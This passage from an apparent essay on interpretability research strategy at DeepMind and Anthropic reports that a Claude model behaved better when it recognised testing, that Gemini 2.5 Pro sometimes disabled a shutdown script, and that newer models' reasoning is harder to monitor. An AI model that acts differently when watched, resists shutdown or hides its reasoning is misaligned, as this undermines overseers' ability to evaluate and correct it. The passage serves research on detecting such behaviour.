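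The team also concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features, without knowing how a lower error would be useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as whether SAE features help detect harmful requests.

Its main example of the alternative is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, and did not need to examine the model's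 internals. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and once the prompt made this clear, it always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

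The two teams' reasons differ on the value of a model's written reasoning. DeepMind's team had been impressed by how much it could learn from this source, while Lindsey is worried that it is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So although Anthropic has moved away from seeking complete explanations, it is still looking inside models, which Lindsey considers more urgent than before.

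### The case for continuing

Neither team claims that full reverse-engineering is impossible. DeepMind's team calls it "one bet among several" and thinks some researchers should pursue it. The team believes that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. If that is right, its approach can achieve a lot by working with the legible part.

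How much of a network has been explained matters more for showing that something is absent than for showing that it is present. Researchers can find a hidden goal by explaining only the part of the network that produces it, but to show that there isn't one, they would have to explain nearly everything else too. Better steering vectors and probes don't solve this problem. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because their methods could easily have missed one.

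*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new practice of judging interpretability methods by whether they beat simpler ones at changing or detecting behaviour. It argues that the research that survives will be whatever wins those comparisons, whether or not it adds to understanding. In the replies to the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo objected more broadly that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

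The appeal to Newton is weak by itself because it would justify almost any research programme, so it doesn't help a researcher choose one or decide when to give up. The DeepMind team's test is more useful for those decisions, and it doesn't exclude ambitious work. A method that decomposed the weights of a real language model could pass the test by predicting, before anyone ran the model, how it would behave on a new kind of prompt.
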